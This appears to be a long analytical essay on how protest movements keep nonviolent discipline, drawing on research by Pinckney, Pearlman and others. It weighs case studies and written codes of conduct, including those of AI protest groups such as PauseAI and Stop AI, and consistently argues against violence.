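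Sit-ins and street protests were not clearly more prone to violence than strikes. The campaign's goal mattered more. An action was 22 per cent less likely to stay nonviolent if the campaign sought to overthrow the government or secede. Governments repressed 29 per cent of these campaigns' actions, compared with 12 per cent for campaigns with reformist goals, but the extra repression did not fully explain why their actions were less likely to stay nonviolent. Pinckney thinks that extreme goals may make extreme tactics seem appropriate.

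All the actions studied took place under undemocratic governments, where protesters could expect far worse treatment than marchers in London or Stockholm, so the 98 and 79 per cent figures can't be assumed to hold in a democracy. The results on diversity, hierarchy and internal disagreement come from only 965 actions in ten campaigns.

The data also depend on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to report a clash than a quiet vigil. *Moving the masses* (Mitchell 2023) also used newswire reports to measure discipline in 13 African campaigns. If reporters notice repression mainly where protests are already turning violent, the link between repression and violence will look stronger than it is.

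A correlation also does not show that repression causes violence. Pinckney measured repression before each action, which helps to establish the order of events. But a government may crack down because it expects violence, and a deepening political crisis may produce both repression and violence. The dataset also lacks information on individual protesters' preferences, so it can test the model's predictions about campaigns but not whether people weigh their choices as the model describes.

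### Serbia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan

Pinckney also compared three uprisings that followed disputed elections in formerly communist countries. Activists in Georgia and Kyrgyzstan copied methods from the earlier uprisings, and all three forced out a president, but they differed greatly in how peaceful they were.

In Serbia, students founded Otpor ("Resistance") in 1998 to remove Slobodan Milosevic. They used humour and street theatre, and stayed almost entirely nonviolent through years of arrests and beatings. But the leaders of the wider opposition alliance that joined them in 2000 agreed to answer police force with equal force, and stockpiled weapons while publicly calling for civil disobedience. On 5 October, hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade. Some pushed police aside at roadblocks, and others answered batons and tear gas with stones, bottles and fists. Leaders physically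 stopped some attacks on officers. Pinckney classes the campaign as mostly nonviolent.

Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 was almost completely nonviolent. Georgians remembered the civil war of the early 1990s, when armed factions fought in the capital's streets. The opposition leader Mikheil Saakashvili repeatedly warned that even a small breach would give the government "grounds for a provocation". When a march towards the presidential palace threatened to end in a confrontation, the leaders called off their sit-in and asked supporters to stop paying taxes instead. Later, when the security forces were already refusing to act against the protesters, Saakashvili led a group into parliament carrying roses.

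Kyrgyzstan's Tulip Revolution of 2005 was, in Pinckney's words, "barely nonviolent". It began with mostly peaceful local protests about election fraud. Protesters then occupied government buildings in Osh and Jalalabad and fought back when police came to remove them. People died on both sides. The next day the opposition violently drove out the police and destroyed the Jalalabad police station. On 24 March a crowd stormed the seat of government in the capital, Bishkek, after hours of fighting in which some young protesters carried batons and wooden shields. Several leaders had told followers to stay peaceful but had also threatened reprisals if the police attacked.

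The outcomes closely matched what leaders told protesters. Georgian leaders consistently demanded nonviolence, Serbian leaders sent mixed messages, and Kyrgyz leaders said that violence was acceptable in response to violence. A promise to stay peaceful until attacked stops applying during an attack, when discipline matters most. The Kyrgyz opposition had clear chains of command, so its leaders probably could have enforced a stricter rule if they had wanted one.

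Violence also clustered around places that protesters were trying to hold or capture. The Georgians gave up ground when a clash seemed likely, while the Kyrgyz opposition fought to keep buildings and to retake those it had lost. Unlike in the statistics, earlier concessions were associated with less violence in these cases. Serbian and Georgian protesters had won concessions from their governments several years before, and both campaigns were more peaceful than the Kyrgyz one. Pinckney suggests that protesters gain faith in peaceful protest from an old victory but become overconfident after a recent one.

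Serbia's experience is the most relevant to open movements. Otpor's small, trained membership endured repression for years, and discipline slipped only when a much larger crowd arrived without the same training. Growth can therefore weaken discipline even if the original members behave as before.

Three cases are too few to separate all these influences. Georgia had the most consistent leaders but also the shortest campaign, with about three weeks of major activity, and the government aimed its violence narrowly at opposition leaders. Nobody can tell how well Georgian protesters would have kept their discipline in fighting like that in Osh. All three campaigns had diverse crowds by their peak, which is consistent with the statistical finding that diversity makes little difference.

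### When protest keeps failing

Participants may also turn to violence because they lose faith in peaceful methods. Pinckney gives the example of Syria, where months of almost entirely peaceful protest in 2011 failed to remove Bashar al-Assad and the opposition increasingly took up arms. In the model's terms, failure lowers the preference for nonviolent action. But most people whose protests fail do not take up arms, and many stop protesting.

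Psychologists have tried to explain both reactions with the DIME model, named after the initials of four responses to failure. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*. According to the model, success encourages people to continue with the same tactics. After a failure, some people stop identifying with the movement and leave (disidentification), while others change tactics (innovation), sometimes by breaking the law. Still others come to see the cause as more morally important (moralisation) and put more energy into what they were already doing, such as lobbying (energisation).

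In this research, "radical" covers illegal acts, sabotage and civil disobedience, so a person who switches from petitions to peaceful sit-ins has become more radical without becoming violent. People can also go back to conventional tactics after radical ones fail.

Winnifred Louis and colleagues tested the model in nine experiments with 1,663 people, on issues including the environment, immigration, abortion and same-sex marriage. Participants imagined taking either conventional or radical action for a movement, and the researchers told them whether it had succeeded. Failure made people more likely to stop identifying with the movement, especially if they had imagined radical action. People whose conventional tactics had failed were more inclined to try something new, and failure in general increased support for radical tactics. People may react less strongly, or more recklessly, to the imagined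 defeats in these experiments than to real ones.

Thomas and colleagues then used these results to build a computer simulation in which 1,000 protesters, all starting with conventional tactics, went through many rounds of protest. In each round, an authority announced that the protest had succeeded or failed. Protesters could reinterpret a failure as a partial success, either alone or after hearing from others in a social network. They then decided whether to continue and with which tactics.

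The movement lasted when the authority was responsive, announcing failure 20 per cent of the time, and protesters readily reinterpreted failures. After 10,000 rounds, 48 per cent of protesters were inactive but favoured conventional tactics, 31 per cent were active and alternated between conventional and radical tactics, and 14 per cent were active and used conventional tactics. The researchers then raised the failure rate to 80 per cent and made failures hard to reinterpret. This left 79 per cent inactive but inclined towards radical tactics, while 14 per cent continued with conventional protest.

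When Thomas and colleagues varied the rate of failure and how easily people could reinterpret it, people who were both active and consistently radical never made up more than 4 per cent of the total. Repeated failure mostly led people to leave the movement, but many of those who left might act radically if something brought them back. The researchers compare them to dry tinder awaiting a spark, and suggest that they may explain why some mass uprisings seem to start without warning.

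The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, which leave out organisations that could recruit or restrain people, an opposing movement, and police. Its most useful result for organisers is that even constant failure did not radicalise people who could see some progress in what they had done. A campaign can make progress visible by setting intermediate goals, such as a first parliamentary debate or a new local group, as long as the gains are real, since supporters who discover that their leaders exaggerated may trust them less.

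The DIME model doesn't fit easily with Pinckney's finding on concessions, since success should encourage peaceful protesters to remain peaceful. Both could be right if people disagree about what counts as success. A government's offer may satisfy moderates but look like a defeat or a trick to those who wanted all their demands met. This explanation is plausible, but neither Pinckney nor Thomas and colleagues tested it.

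### Who is more likely to support violence

People at the same protest react differently to the same police and the same setbacks. *Individual-Level Perspectives on Mobilisation, Protest and Radicalisation* (Peterscheck, Marsden and Salman, 2025) reviews 90 documents on why this happens and focuses on liberal democracies. It also covers the influence of groups and the police. CREST, a British research centre on security threats funded by the Home Office, published the review.

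Anger is a poor predictor of violence. Tausch and colleagues surveyed students in Germany, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain, and found that anger was associated with demonstrations and petitions but not with violence. However, British Muslims who felt contempt over their country's foreign policy were more likely to support violence against military and civilian targets. An angry person may still want the opponent to change, whereas contempt involves giving up on reconciliation. Sadness tends to make people withdraw, and fear can either keep them at home or lead them to protest.

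People who struggle to adapt to new circumstances, know little about politics or believe conspiracy theories are also more likely to support violence. In a sample of 503 university students, those who carefully weighed risks, drawbacks and benefits before making decisions supported violence less, whether they were on the left or the right. Pinckney's model assumes that protesters make decisions this way, so it may describe the people most likely to turn violent less well than it describes everyone else.

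Peterscheck and colleagues rate the evidence on personality as very strong. Cruelty, low empathy and lack of restraint are all associated with support for violence. So is obsessive passion, an uncontrollable urge to pursue a cause. People with equally strong passion that they can control tend towards peaceful activism, so organisers need not treat intense commitment as a danger in itself.

Some people turn to violence after losing their sense that they matter, perhaps through unemployment, humiliation or isolation. A study of about 1,500 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States linked this kind of loss to political violence, but the person also needed an ideology that justified violence. In other research, the link between obsessive passion and violent activism weakened when people regained the sense that they mattered. A movement can offer people that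 sense through useful work and recognition.

Strong attachment to a group can also increase the risk of violence. Varmann and colleagues combined 90 studies, covering 36,880 participants, and found that people who felt "fused" with a group, as if they and it were one, were more willing to fight or die for it. But Chinchilla and colleagues found that fused people were more willing than others to use violence only if they strongly believed that violence was morally acceptable. Their willingness to act peacefully did not depend on that belief. This gives organisers a reason to argue openly against violence, because the argument may matter most for the most devoted members.

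People can come to support violence when they think their group's existence is threatened. Among Tamil Canadians with a strong political identity, those with little fear for their group's future supported peaceful protest, while those with great fear were more likely to support violence. This research studied ethnic communities with relatives in war zones, so the finding is only suggestive for movements that warn of human extinction. People are also more willing to justify violence when they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong and believe that everyone around them agrees. Social media can make that agreement seem more widespread than it is.

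The police can influence whether participants turn to violence. When officers attack a crowd indiscriminately, people who arrived as separate groups start to see themselves as one group with a common enemy, and they feel strong enough to fight back. At the 2014 G20 summit in Brisbane, police separated protesters into groups. Those who identified with the protesters as a whole saw the police as more threatening, which made them more likely to regard violence as justified. In Hong Kong in 2019, limited repression reduced protesters' support for violence, but repression they considered disproportionate increased it.

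This research complicates Pinckney's conclusion that protesters do not react at once. Pinckney tested whether repression of one action made the next one violent, which gives little evidence about whether a crowd will fight back within minutes of a police charge, as crowds did in Belgrade and Osh. Organisers who might have weeks to respond to a pattern of repression may have only moments to respond to a baton charge.

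*What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* is a machine-learning reanalysis of surveys and experiments from 1995 to 2025. It sorts the individual predictors into politically important identities, psychological characteristics and attitudes towards the political system. Young adults were the most likely to support violence in many recent surveys, particularly in the United States. Gender was hardly linked to support for violence, although research on people who actually commit violence does find a link. Pinckney cited the view that women are often best at keeping nonviolent discipline, but did not test it.

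The different results for gender show why support for violence is a poor proxy for actual violence. Most of these studies asked people what they would approve of or consider doing, and very few people who approve of violence ever attack anyone. Even traits that do raise the risk of violence are poor predictors of who will commit it. If one supporter in 10,000 would commit violence and some trait tripled that risk, 9,997 out of every 10,000 people with the trait would never commit any. An organiser who excluded everyone with such a trait would lose many good members and might leave some of them feeling humiliated and isolated.

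Attitudes can change, however, and young people's seem to change most. In an American experiment designed to reduce support for political violence, young participants responded by far the most strongly. Young participants also responded most strongly in an Indian experiment designed to increase such support.

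## Writing the rule: what a movement forbids

Protesters in Serbia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan largely behaved as their leaders had told them to. But many people at an open march never hear a leader speak, so organisers put the rule in writing. They may publish a code of conduct for everyone at an event, or ask each participant to sign a pledge.

A written rule lets participants know what others expect of them before they arrive. It also helps them correct one another. Someone who sees a friend pick up a stone can point to the rule they both agreed to, instead of arguing about morality in the middle of a crowd. If the friend throws it anyway, organisers can exclude them for breaking a known condition of taking part.

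Outsiders read these rules too. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain in 2018 that practises mass civil disobedience, printed its code on a pocket-sized flyer. *The Rebel Agreement* (Extinction Rebellion, 2019) describes the code as a basis for trust between members and the public, and a way to attract the many people the movement needs.

### Pledges and codes in use

In 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders ran a campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Its workshops trained more than 3,000 people, according to Bhamwiki's *Nonviolence pledge*. Volunteers at the workshops signed a card with ten commandments. Most concerned the signer's inner life and included instructions to pray daily and seek reconciliation rather than victory. Signers also promised to be courteous to friend and foe and to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart".

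The card did not define violence or list forbidden acts. It could be general because signers had practised in workshops, and because the tenth commandment required them to follow the movement's directions, so someone at the scene could settle whatever the card left open.

Participants in that year's March on Washington signed a very different card. The *Pledge Card* (1963) committed them to march, vote, write letters and support nonviolent protest. A promise of effort is useful for keeping people involved after they go home, but it gives a marshal little to cite when somebody misbehaves.

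Extinction Rebellion has changed its rule over time. In 2019, members agreed to show respect to everyone, including the police; to use no violence, "physical or verbal"; to carry no weapons; and not to hide from the legal consequences of their actions. A later version, the *Rebel Code*, also banned masks, except those needed because of Covid-19. The *Rebel Agreement* (2024) keeps the bans on violence and weapons but drops the promises to show respect to the police and not to hide from legal consequences. Members now agree not to talk to the police unless trained to do so, and to protect each other's identities around the authorities.

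The new wording protects people from prosecution, but openness helps the public distinguish civil disobedience from ordinary crime. A habit of concealment also makes it harder to find out who broke the rule.

PauseAI has two codes. Under its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, participants promise to avoid "physical or verbal aggression", obey the law, report breaches, and cooperate with the police unless an instruction conflicts with their rights or safety. The last point, "Action over doom", is unusual. It asks participants to concentrate on solutions, which may help people who are losing faith in peaceful protest. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans harassment and threats in the group's meetings and online spaces.

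PauseAI's protest code gives a strategic reason for nonviolence: violence would undermine the group's message. After attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the group gave a moral reason. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called violence "morally wrong" and said that PauseAI rejected personal attacks because they were unethical, not because they were ineffective.

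PauseAI US has stricter rules about language. In a public statement in November 2025, it said that volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers vet signs and reject some, such as those with pictures of blood that could suggest violence. They forbid exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as a threat. They also assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

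Stop AI allows more. In a proposal from around the start of 2025, the group endorsed roadblocks and barricades at company entrances, promised never to turn violent and said it would condemn anyone who did. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes the group's website as calling nonviolent resistance "the only answer". But in the proposal, the group also urges readers to do "everything possible, short of violence" to stop AI that surpasses humans. Violence is the only limit this sets, and the proposal does not define it.

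Announcements for large marches are often even vaguer. Stop the AI Race advertised one as "peaceful, nonviolent" and invited people to bring their families and dogs. PauseAI described the joint London march of February 2026 as "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police". The second description is more useful because it also rules out lawbreaking, but a newcomer wouldn't learn from either one what to do if another marcher starts spraying paint.

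### Where groups draw the line

PauseAI and PauseAI US allow only lawful action. Participants can look up most of what this rule allows, and the groups can plan openly with the police. But the government can change what the rule allows. When British ministers tightened protest law after Just Stop Oil's blockades, any group with this rule had to give up whatever the new laws banned. The rule also allows some acts that frighten people, because they are legal.

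Stop AI and Extinction Rebellion allow peaceful lawbreaking. Groups that do so need their own rule for what remains forbidden, because they can't simply ban whatever is illegal. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by one of the group's organisers, announced a peaceful sit-in at the company's gate and ruled out working with any activist who had "other plans". In February 2025, according to WIRED, police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of OpenAI's office.

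Some groups also allow property damage, usually on the condition that nobody gets hurt. This limit is the hardest to apply, because the person doing the damage has to judge whether a building is empty and what depends on the equipment inside.

### Property damage and the meaning of violence

People who want to keep property damage separate from violence argue that breaking a window is morally different from hurting a person. If one word covers both, they say, it obscures that difference and lets a company describe activists with spray paint in the same terms as an attempted murderer. Members of Extinction Rebellion broke windows at the London headquarters of Barclays bank in April 2021 and regarded the action as nonviolent. The group's short code did not mention property, so they could reasonably claim to have followed it.

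The case for counting property damage as violence rests mostly on its consequences. Much of the public already calls it violence, and activists who have to explain their own definition on the news have lost some of the argument. Damage can also escalate into physical conflict, since owners and guards may lawfully use some force to protect property. It can injure people the activists never meant to harm, because arsonists, for example, cannot be sure that a building is empty. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that AI infrastructure is connected to hospitals and other critical systems, so sabotaging a data centre could harm patients far away.

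These arguments are strong against arson and sabotage, and weaker against chalk on a pavement. But a group can forbid an act without calling it violent, so that people who disagree about the meaning of violence can all follow the rule. Stop the Money Pipeline, an American climate coalition, lists "We will not destroy property" among its promises. Together We Will's *Protest guidelines for today*, a handout for a protest outside an American business in 2025, told participants that they would not obstruct traffic, enter the business, stop anyone entering or leaving, or damage property.

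PauseAI and Stop AI both count property damage as violence, but a newcomer could not learn this from PauseAI's two codes or Stop AI's proposal. Adding one sentence would fix this.

### Diversity of tactics

Some activists object to any common rule and favour "diversity of tactics", under which each group chooses its own methods and the others respect its choice. In practice the phrase often signals tolerance of property damage. Dissident Voice's *Debating Violence in the Occupy Movement* (2012) uses it for tactics that include property damage and armed retaliation against the police, but not bombing or armed insurrection.

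The best-known version is the St Paul Principles, which activist groups agreed on in 2008 before protests at the Republican National Convention in St Paul, Minnesota. The groups promised to respect a diversity of tactics and one another's plans, and to keep different kinds of action apart in time or space. They also agreed to keep criticism inside the movement rather than denounce fellow activists in public, to oppose state repression of dissent, and not to help the police act against activists.

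The dispute resumed in 2012, during the Occupy protests against economic inequality. It was about the black bloc, in which protesters dress in black, hide their faces and move together, sometimes to smash windows or confront the police. The journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Cancer in Occupy*, called its presence "a gift from heaven" to the security state. He argued that the authorities had shut down Occupy's camps because the camps' nonviolence gave them such broad appeal. Jacobin's *The Window at Starbucks* (2012) summarises the rest of the complaint, that confrontation alienates the mainstream and gives the state a justification for repression.

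The anthropologist David Graeber, who replied in *Concerning the Violent Peace-Police*, had joined many black blocs but had never destroyed property. Most of those blocs had damaged nothing. Critics also pointed out that a black bloc is a tactic rather than an organisation, so nobody can expel "the black bloc" from a movement. This gives organisers a reason to write rules about acts instead of factions.

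The anarchist writer Peter Gelderloos, in *The Surgeons of Occupy*, objected to the word "cancer". States and hostile newspapers have long described their enemies as a disease to justify repressing them, and the police had recently called the Occupy camps a health threat to justify evicting them. Activists who denounce allies may therefore give the state arguments for repression. They may also be relying on a false news report, and a public quarrel can split a movement. Others ask who has the standing to define violence for everyone. Even Extinction Rebellion NYC's *Action Consensus*, which commits members to being "strictly nonviolent", calls nonviolence "a privilege that is not available to everybody".

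But a promise of silence gives the most extreme participants a lot of power. Suppose that 9,970 people in a crowd of 10,000 want a peaceful march and 30 break windows. The 30 change what the newspapers cover and how the police treat the crowd, and the others have no say. A ban on window-breaking also restricts the 30, but they can still march, or hold a separate action under their own name. Extinction Rebellion gives a similar reason for making nonviolence non-negotiable, saying that departing from it would put the whole international network at risk.

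The St Paul approach keeps the groups apart. That can protect families from a police charge, but it does less to protect a movement's reputation, because people watching at home may not know that the windows were broken three streets from the march. Research on radical flanks suggests that moderates benefit most from the contrast with radicals when they openly dissociate from them. Groups that promise never to criticise one another in public give up the easiest way to make that distinction.

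The promise not to help the police is even riskier. In November 2025, according to its public statement, Stop AI feared that its co-founder Sam Kirchner might attack AI company employees. It informed the police, alerted the companies and publicly disavowed Kirchner's actions. A strict reading of the St Paul Principles would have forbidden all three steps, even though lives might have been at risk. Graeber and Gelderloos have a good case against dehumanising language, but organisers can take it seriously and still say publicly that an act broke their rule.

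### Hard cases

The table shows how well each kind of rule, with no other rules in place, covers six acts that an AI protest group might face.

| Act | Lawful action only | Peaceful lawbreaking allowed | Property damage allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti on an office | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| Broken window | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Blocked office door | Usually forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
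| Hunger strike | Usually allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publishing a home address | Depends on local law | Unclear | Unclear |
| Joke about killing an executive | Depends on local law | Unclear | Unclear |

**Graffiti** is hard to classify for groups that allow peaceful lawbreaking. Some people who count a smashed window as violence would not count a painted slogan, because painting it involves no force. A group could permit washable chalk on public pavements and forbid paint, etching and any marking on a private building.

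PauseAI's protest code forbids illegal acts, such as breaking a window, but it applies only to participants in a PauseAI protest. The community code applies only in PauseAI's own spaces. Neither clearly covers a volunteer who breaks an AI company's window alone at night, which is when a group would most want to show that it had forbidden the act. The rule should cover anything a member does for the cause, at an event or elsewhere.

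**Blocking an office door** can be peaceful and still dangerous, because it could trap people inside during a fire. PauseAI US refused to let Stop AI's future founders chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstruct people trying to leave. A group that permits blockades should require participants to keep an emergency exit open and let anyone leave.

**Publishing a home address** would break PauseAI's community code if it amounted to a threat, since the code bans threats made by "sharing someone's private information". A member could answer that the address was in a public register, or that the aim was a peaceful vigil outside. After the attacks on Altman's home, neither answer should be enough. A clearer rule would forbid members from sharing the home address, family details or movements of anyone at an AI company for any purpose, even if the information is already public.

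**A joke about killing an executive** is another case that PauseAI's rules don't clearly cover. They forbid jokes that demean people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, but not for their jobs. A moderator could treat the joke as a threat, but its author would say that nobody took it seriously. PauseAI US's ban on figurative threats covers the joke at a protest, and a group could apply the same ban online.

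Stop AI's forum has a broader rule. According to the group's account in Goldman, the man later accused of firebombing Altman's home had asked there whether "speaking about violence" would get him banned, and was told firmly that it would. Applied literally, that answer would also silence a member seeking advice about a friend's violent remarks. Animal Think Tank, an animal rights organisation, words its rule more precisely, barring members from "endorsing physical violence of any form". A rule on speech could ban threatening, praising, encouraging or joking about violence, and tell people where to report a concern.

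**Hunger strikes** are the hardest to classify. AI protesters have used them since at least September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) counted three men on hunger strike that month. In November 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another outside Anthropic. Callender wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, and to stop developing AI altogether. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender also wants Anthropic to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. The fast reached its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

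A hunger striker harms nobody else, and Gene Sharp listed fasting among the methods of nonviolent action. But the striker uses the prospect of their own injury or death as pressure. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that a fast of 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic". A commenter on the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* said that such fasts aim to win attention or to coerce an opponent. The commenter expected the 2025 strike to do neither and thought it closer to self-harm than to legitimate protest. The strikes have won some attention, at least from the local and technology press.

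Coercion alone is a poor reason to object to hunger strikes, since ordinary strikes and boycotts also coerce. The danger to the hunger striker is a better reason, but a rule against violence doesn't address it, so organisers need a separate policy. They could refuse to recruit anyone for a fast, insist on medical supervision, and choose in advance someone the striker trusts who can press them to stop. They should also decide whether the group endorses the fast, because supporters may copy it.

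### Whether written pledges change behaviour

The Birmingham campaign is the most encouraging example. New World Encyclopedia's *Birmingham campaign* records that the student marchers stayed nonviolent while some bystanders did not. But the marchers had chosen to join a nonviolent campaign, and many of its volunteers had gone through workshops, so nobody can tell how much the card added.

Large comparative studies do not show whether written pledges prevent violence. Pinckney's main findings concern repression, concessions and how a campaign is organised. Pinckney's model does give a reason to expect pledges to have some effect, since guilt at breaking a promise counts as a punishment for violence.

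Stop AI's experience shows that a rule may do little to restrain the people who worry organisers most. Kirchner helped found the group with an explicit policy of nonviolence and publicly endorsed that policy many times before allegedly assaulting a colleague. The man accused of the firebombing stopped posting on the forum when he learned its rule. The rule may have kept violent talk off the forum, but it did not prevent the attack he is accused of, and once he stopped posting, other members had less chance to notice that something was wrong.

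A proper test would compare similar marchers who had and had not signed a pledge, and no published study appears to have done so. Violence at most marches is too rare for a small trial to detect a difference. If one marcher in 1,000 normally turned violent and a pledge halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and AI protests draw hundreds. Their organisers could more easily test whether marchers remember the rule, by asking them on the day what they would do if someone next to them picked up a stone.

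## Choosing between central control and independent local groups

A written rule doesn't settle who may call or cancel an action in the movement's name. A movement can give those powers to central leaders or leave them with independent local groups. Central leaders can call off a march that looks likely to end in a fight. Local groups know their own members, and the police cannot stop them all by arresting one committee. Researchers disagree about which arrangement keeps protest more peaceful, partly because they have measured different things.

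### Pearlman's case for cohesion

In *Violence, Nonviolence and the Palestinian National Movement* (2012), Wendy Pearlman examines why the movement used peaceful protest at some times and violence at others between 1918 and 2008. Pearlman explains that peaceful mass protest needs coordination, because many people have to do the same thing at once, and collective restraint, because some of them will want to hit back when the other side uses force. Pearlman argues that only a cohesive movement can manage both, and judges cohesion by three signs: leaders whom the movement accepts as legitimate, institutions in which different groups can agree on policy, and popular consensus on goals.

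In a fragmented movement, nobody has the authority to stop an escalation once it starts. Rival factions also compete by escalating, which scholars call outbidding. A united movement can also choose violence, so Pearlman doesn't claim that unity guarantees peace.

The Arab revolt of 1936 to 1939 against British rule in Palestine illustrates the argument. Local committees declared a general strike in April 1936 and pressed the leading families into forming a joint body, the Arab Higher Committee, which gave the strike clear demands. The strike lasted six months, although armed bands also carried out attacks. By the time the revolt resumed in 1937, the families had fallen out and the British had arrested or deported many of the committee activists. The second phase was almost entirely violent, and Pearlman says Palestinians killed more of their own people in it than the British did.

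The two intifadas, or uprisings, against Israeli occupation differed in a similar way. In the first, which began in December 1987, an anonymous leadership from the four main factions published a schedule of protests in leaflets every two weeks, and thousands of local committees followed it. Hamas, which did not belong to that leadership, risked losing popularity if it strayed too far from the consensus. The second intifada, from 2000, had no unified leadership. Factions competed through armed attacks, and at least half a dozen ceasefires broke down. Yet some West Bank communities held peaceful weekly demonstrations against Israel's separation barrier throughout these years. Their organisers told Pearlman this was possible because the local factions had agreed on one trusted committee.

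Repression also changed between these periods, which makes the effect of fragmentation hard to isolate. The British broke up the strike committees before the violent phase of the revolt, and Pearlman accepts that Israeli force did much to make the second intifada an armed uprising. If repression both divides a movement and provokes it to violence, divided movements will be more violent even if the divisions cause little of the violence.

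### Pinckney's evidence against hierarchy

Contrary to Pinckney's expectations, strong, united leadership was associated with worse discipline. Actions were 35 per cent less likely to stay nonviolent when the campaign had a centralised, hierarchical structure, and 28 per cent more likely to stay nonviolent when it had more internal conflict. These figures are probably percentage points, since Pinckney reports the effect of repression that way.

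Pinckney's scale of internal conflict runs from unity to violent competition between groups, but almost all the actions came from campaigns with either no visible conflict or moderate disagreements over policy and ideology. So the finding is that campaigns that argued in public kept better nonviolent discipline than campaigns that appeared united. It provides almost no evidence about factions trying to destroy each other, which is the situation Pearlman worries about. It also rests on only ten campaigns, all under undemocratic governments.

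Pinckney's preferred explanation is that participants are less likely to break rules when they have had a say in how and when those rules apply, as Mattaini suggested in *Strategic Nonviolent Power* (2013). A public argument may be a sign that members have that say. Suppressing disagreement may also lead people who have lost the argument in private to act violently. Erica Chenoweth suggested another explanation to Pinckney, that anti-government movements attract rebellious people who resist taking orders. Pinckney had no data on how members felt about their leaders, so all of these explanations are guesses made after the result was known.

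### Studies of fragmented movements and unorganised protests

Most other research supports Pearlman on fragmentation. In *Social Movement Theory Perspectives on Group Mobilisation, Radicalisation, and Violent Extremism*, Salman, Marsden and Lewis (2025) reviewed 206 documents, mainly about liberal democracies, for CREST. They rate the evidence as very strong that fragmented movements are more prone to violence, and report that movements with central leadership and a tighter hierarchy seem better able to prevent it. They warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect.

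Studies of individual protests suggest the same. Using 25 years of data from Africa, Ives and Lewis (2020) found in *From Rallies to Riots* that protests were more likely to turn violent when they were unorganised and when the state had recently used repression. Peace Science Digest's *Why Do Some Protests Escalate to Violence?* summarises the reasoning: spontaneous protests are easier for people looking for violence to join, and recent repression attracts these people by making peaceful protest seem no safer than fighting. Caiani and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly 1,200 far-right protest events in Germany, Italy and the United States. Loose subcultures and single activists were behind spontaneous, violent events more often than formal groups were.

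These results support organising each protest well, but not necessarily running a whole movement from the centre. A local group can plan a route, appoint marshals and brief everyone who comes without answering to a national leader. The comparison is also uneven, because spontaneous protests often follow a sudden outrage, such as a police killing, when people are already angry. Caiani and colleagues suggest that causation can also run in the other direction. Where the law stops larger groups from organising openly, activists may choose to work as scattered individuals.

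But having several organisations seems less dangerous when they plan together. In Catalonia's independence movement, della Porta and colleagues found that grassroots networks displaced larger, more centralised groups, organised peaceful direct action and helped prevent escalation. In Sweden, Jämte and colleagues examined 3,900 actions by the radical left between 1997 and 2016 and found that violence was clearly less likely when radicals organised protests in coalition with moderates.

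### Why the findings conflict

Researchers use "fragmentation" for several different things. Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour divide it into the number of organisations in a movement, how strongly shared institutions bind them, and how power is distributed among them. None of these describes how strictly an organisation controls its own members. A movement might consist of one loosely run organisation or of six strict ones that are hostile to each other. Pinckney's finding on hierarchy is a warning about strict control within organisations, and Pearlman's is about rivalry between them.

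The first intifada shows that cohesion doesn't require much hierarchy. It is Pearlman's best example of unity, but thousands of local committees carried it out, and its leaders relied on popular support because they had few ways to force anyone to obey.

Pearlman and Pinckney also count violence differently. Pearlman calls the first intifada largely unarmed and nonviolent, although Palestinians often threw stones. Under Pinckney's definition, stone-throwing is a breach of discipline. The two scholars could both be right if a central leadership is good at preventing the use of guns but poor at preventing stone-throwing.

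Salman and colleagues describe a study of 1,124 organisations by Kathleen Cunningham and colleagues, which found that fragmented movements were more likely to adopt violence, but that fragmentation was associated with individual organisations shifting to nonviolence. To see how both can be true, suppose a single large organisation has a 20 per cent chance of turning violent. If ten independent groups replace it, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one turns violent is about 40 per cent, so the public is more likely to see violence from the movement.

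Pinckney's comparison of Serbia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan suggests another explanation, that hierarchy strengthens whatever message the leaders send. The Kyrgyz opposition, the most violent of the three, may also have had the strongest chain of command, but three cases are too few to test the idea. Nobody appears to have tested the ownership explanation. A researcher could ask members of several groups whether they helped make the rules, then record which groups followed them.

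The type of faction also matters. *A Turn to Violence* (Ryckman, 2019) links escalation to groups within a movement that are already organised for violence, particularly when peaceful methods are making no progress. Pearlman's factions had militias, budgets and foreign patrons. Groups that disagree about whether to lobby politicians or block a road have far fewer resources for outbidding each other.

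### Hong Kong in 2019

The Hong Kong protests of 2019 were leaderless largely by choice. Many protesters remembered the Umbrella Movement of 2014, whose participants occupied main roads for 79 days and quarrelled bitterly with the leaders who ran its main stage. They did not want another main stage in 2019. A coalition called the Civil Human Rights Front organised the largest marches but did not direct the movement. Protesters proposed actions on LIHKG, an online forum where users vote posts up or down, and coordinated them through the messaging app Telegram.

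They also adopted a norm against splitting. Peaceful marchers would not condemn people who fought the police, and the fighters would not belittle the marchers. In a popular saying, they were climbing the same mountain, each by their own efforts. The norm resembled the St Paul Principles and addressed the arguments over tactics that had weakened the 2014 protests.

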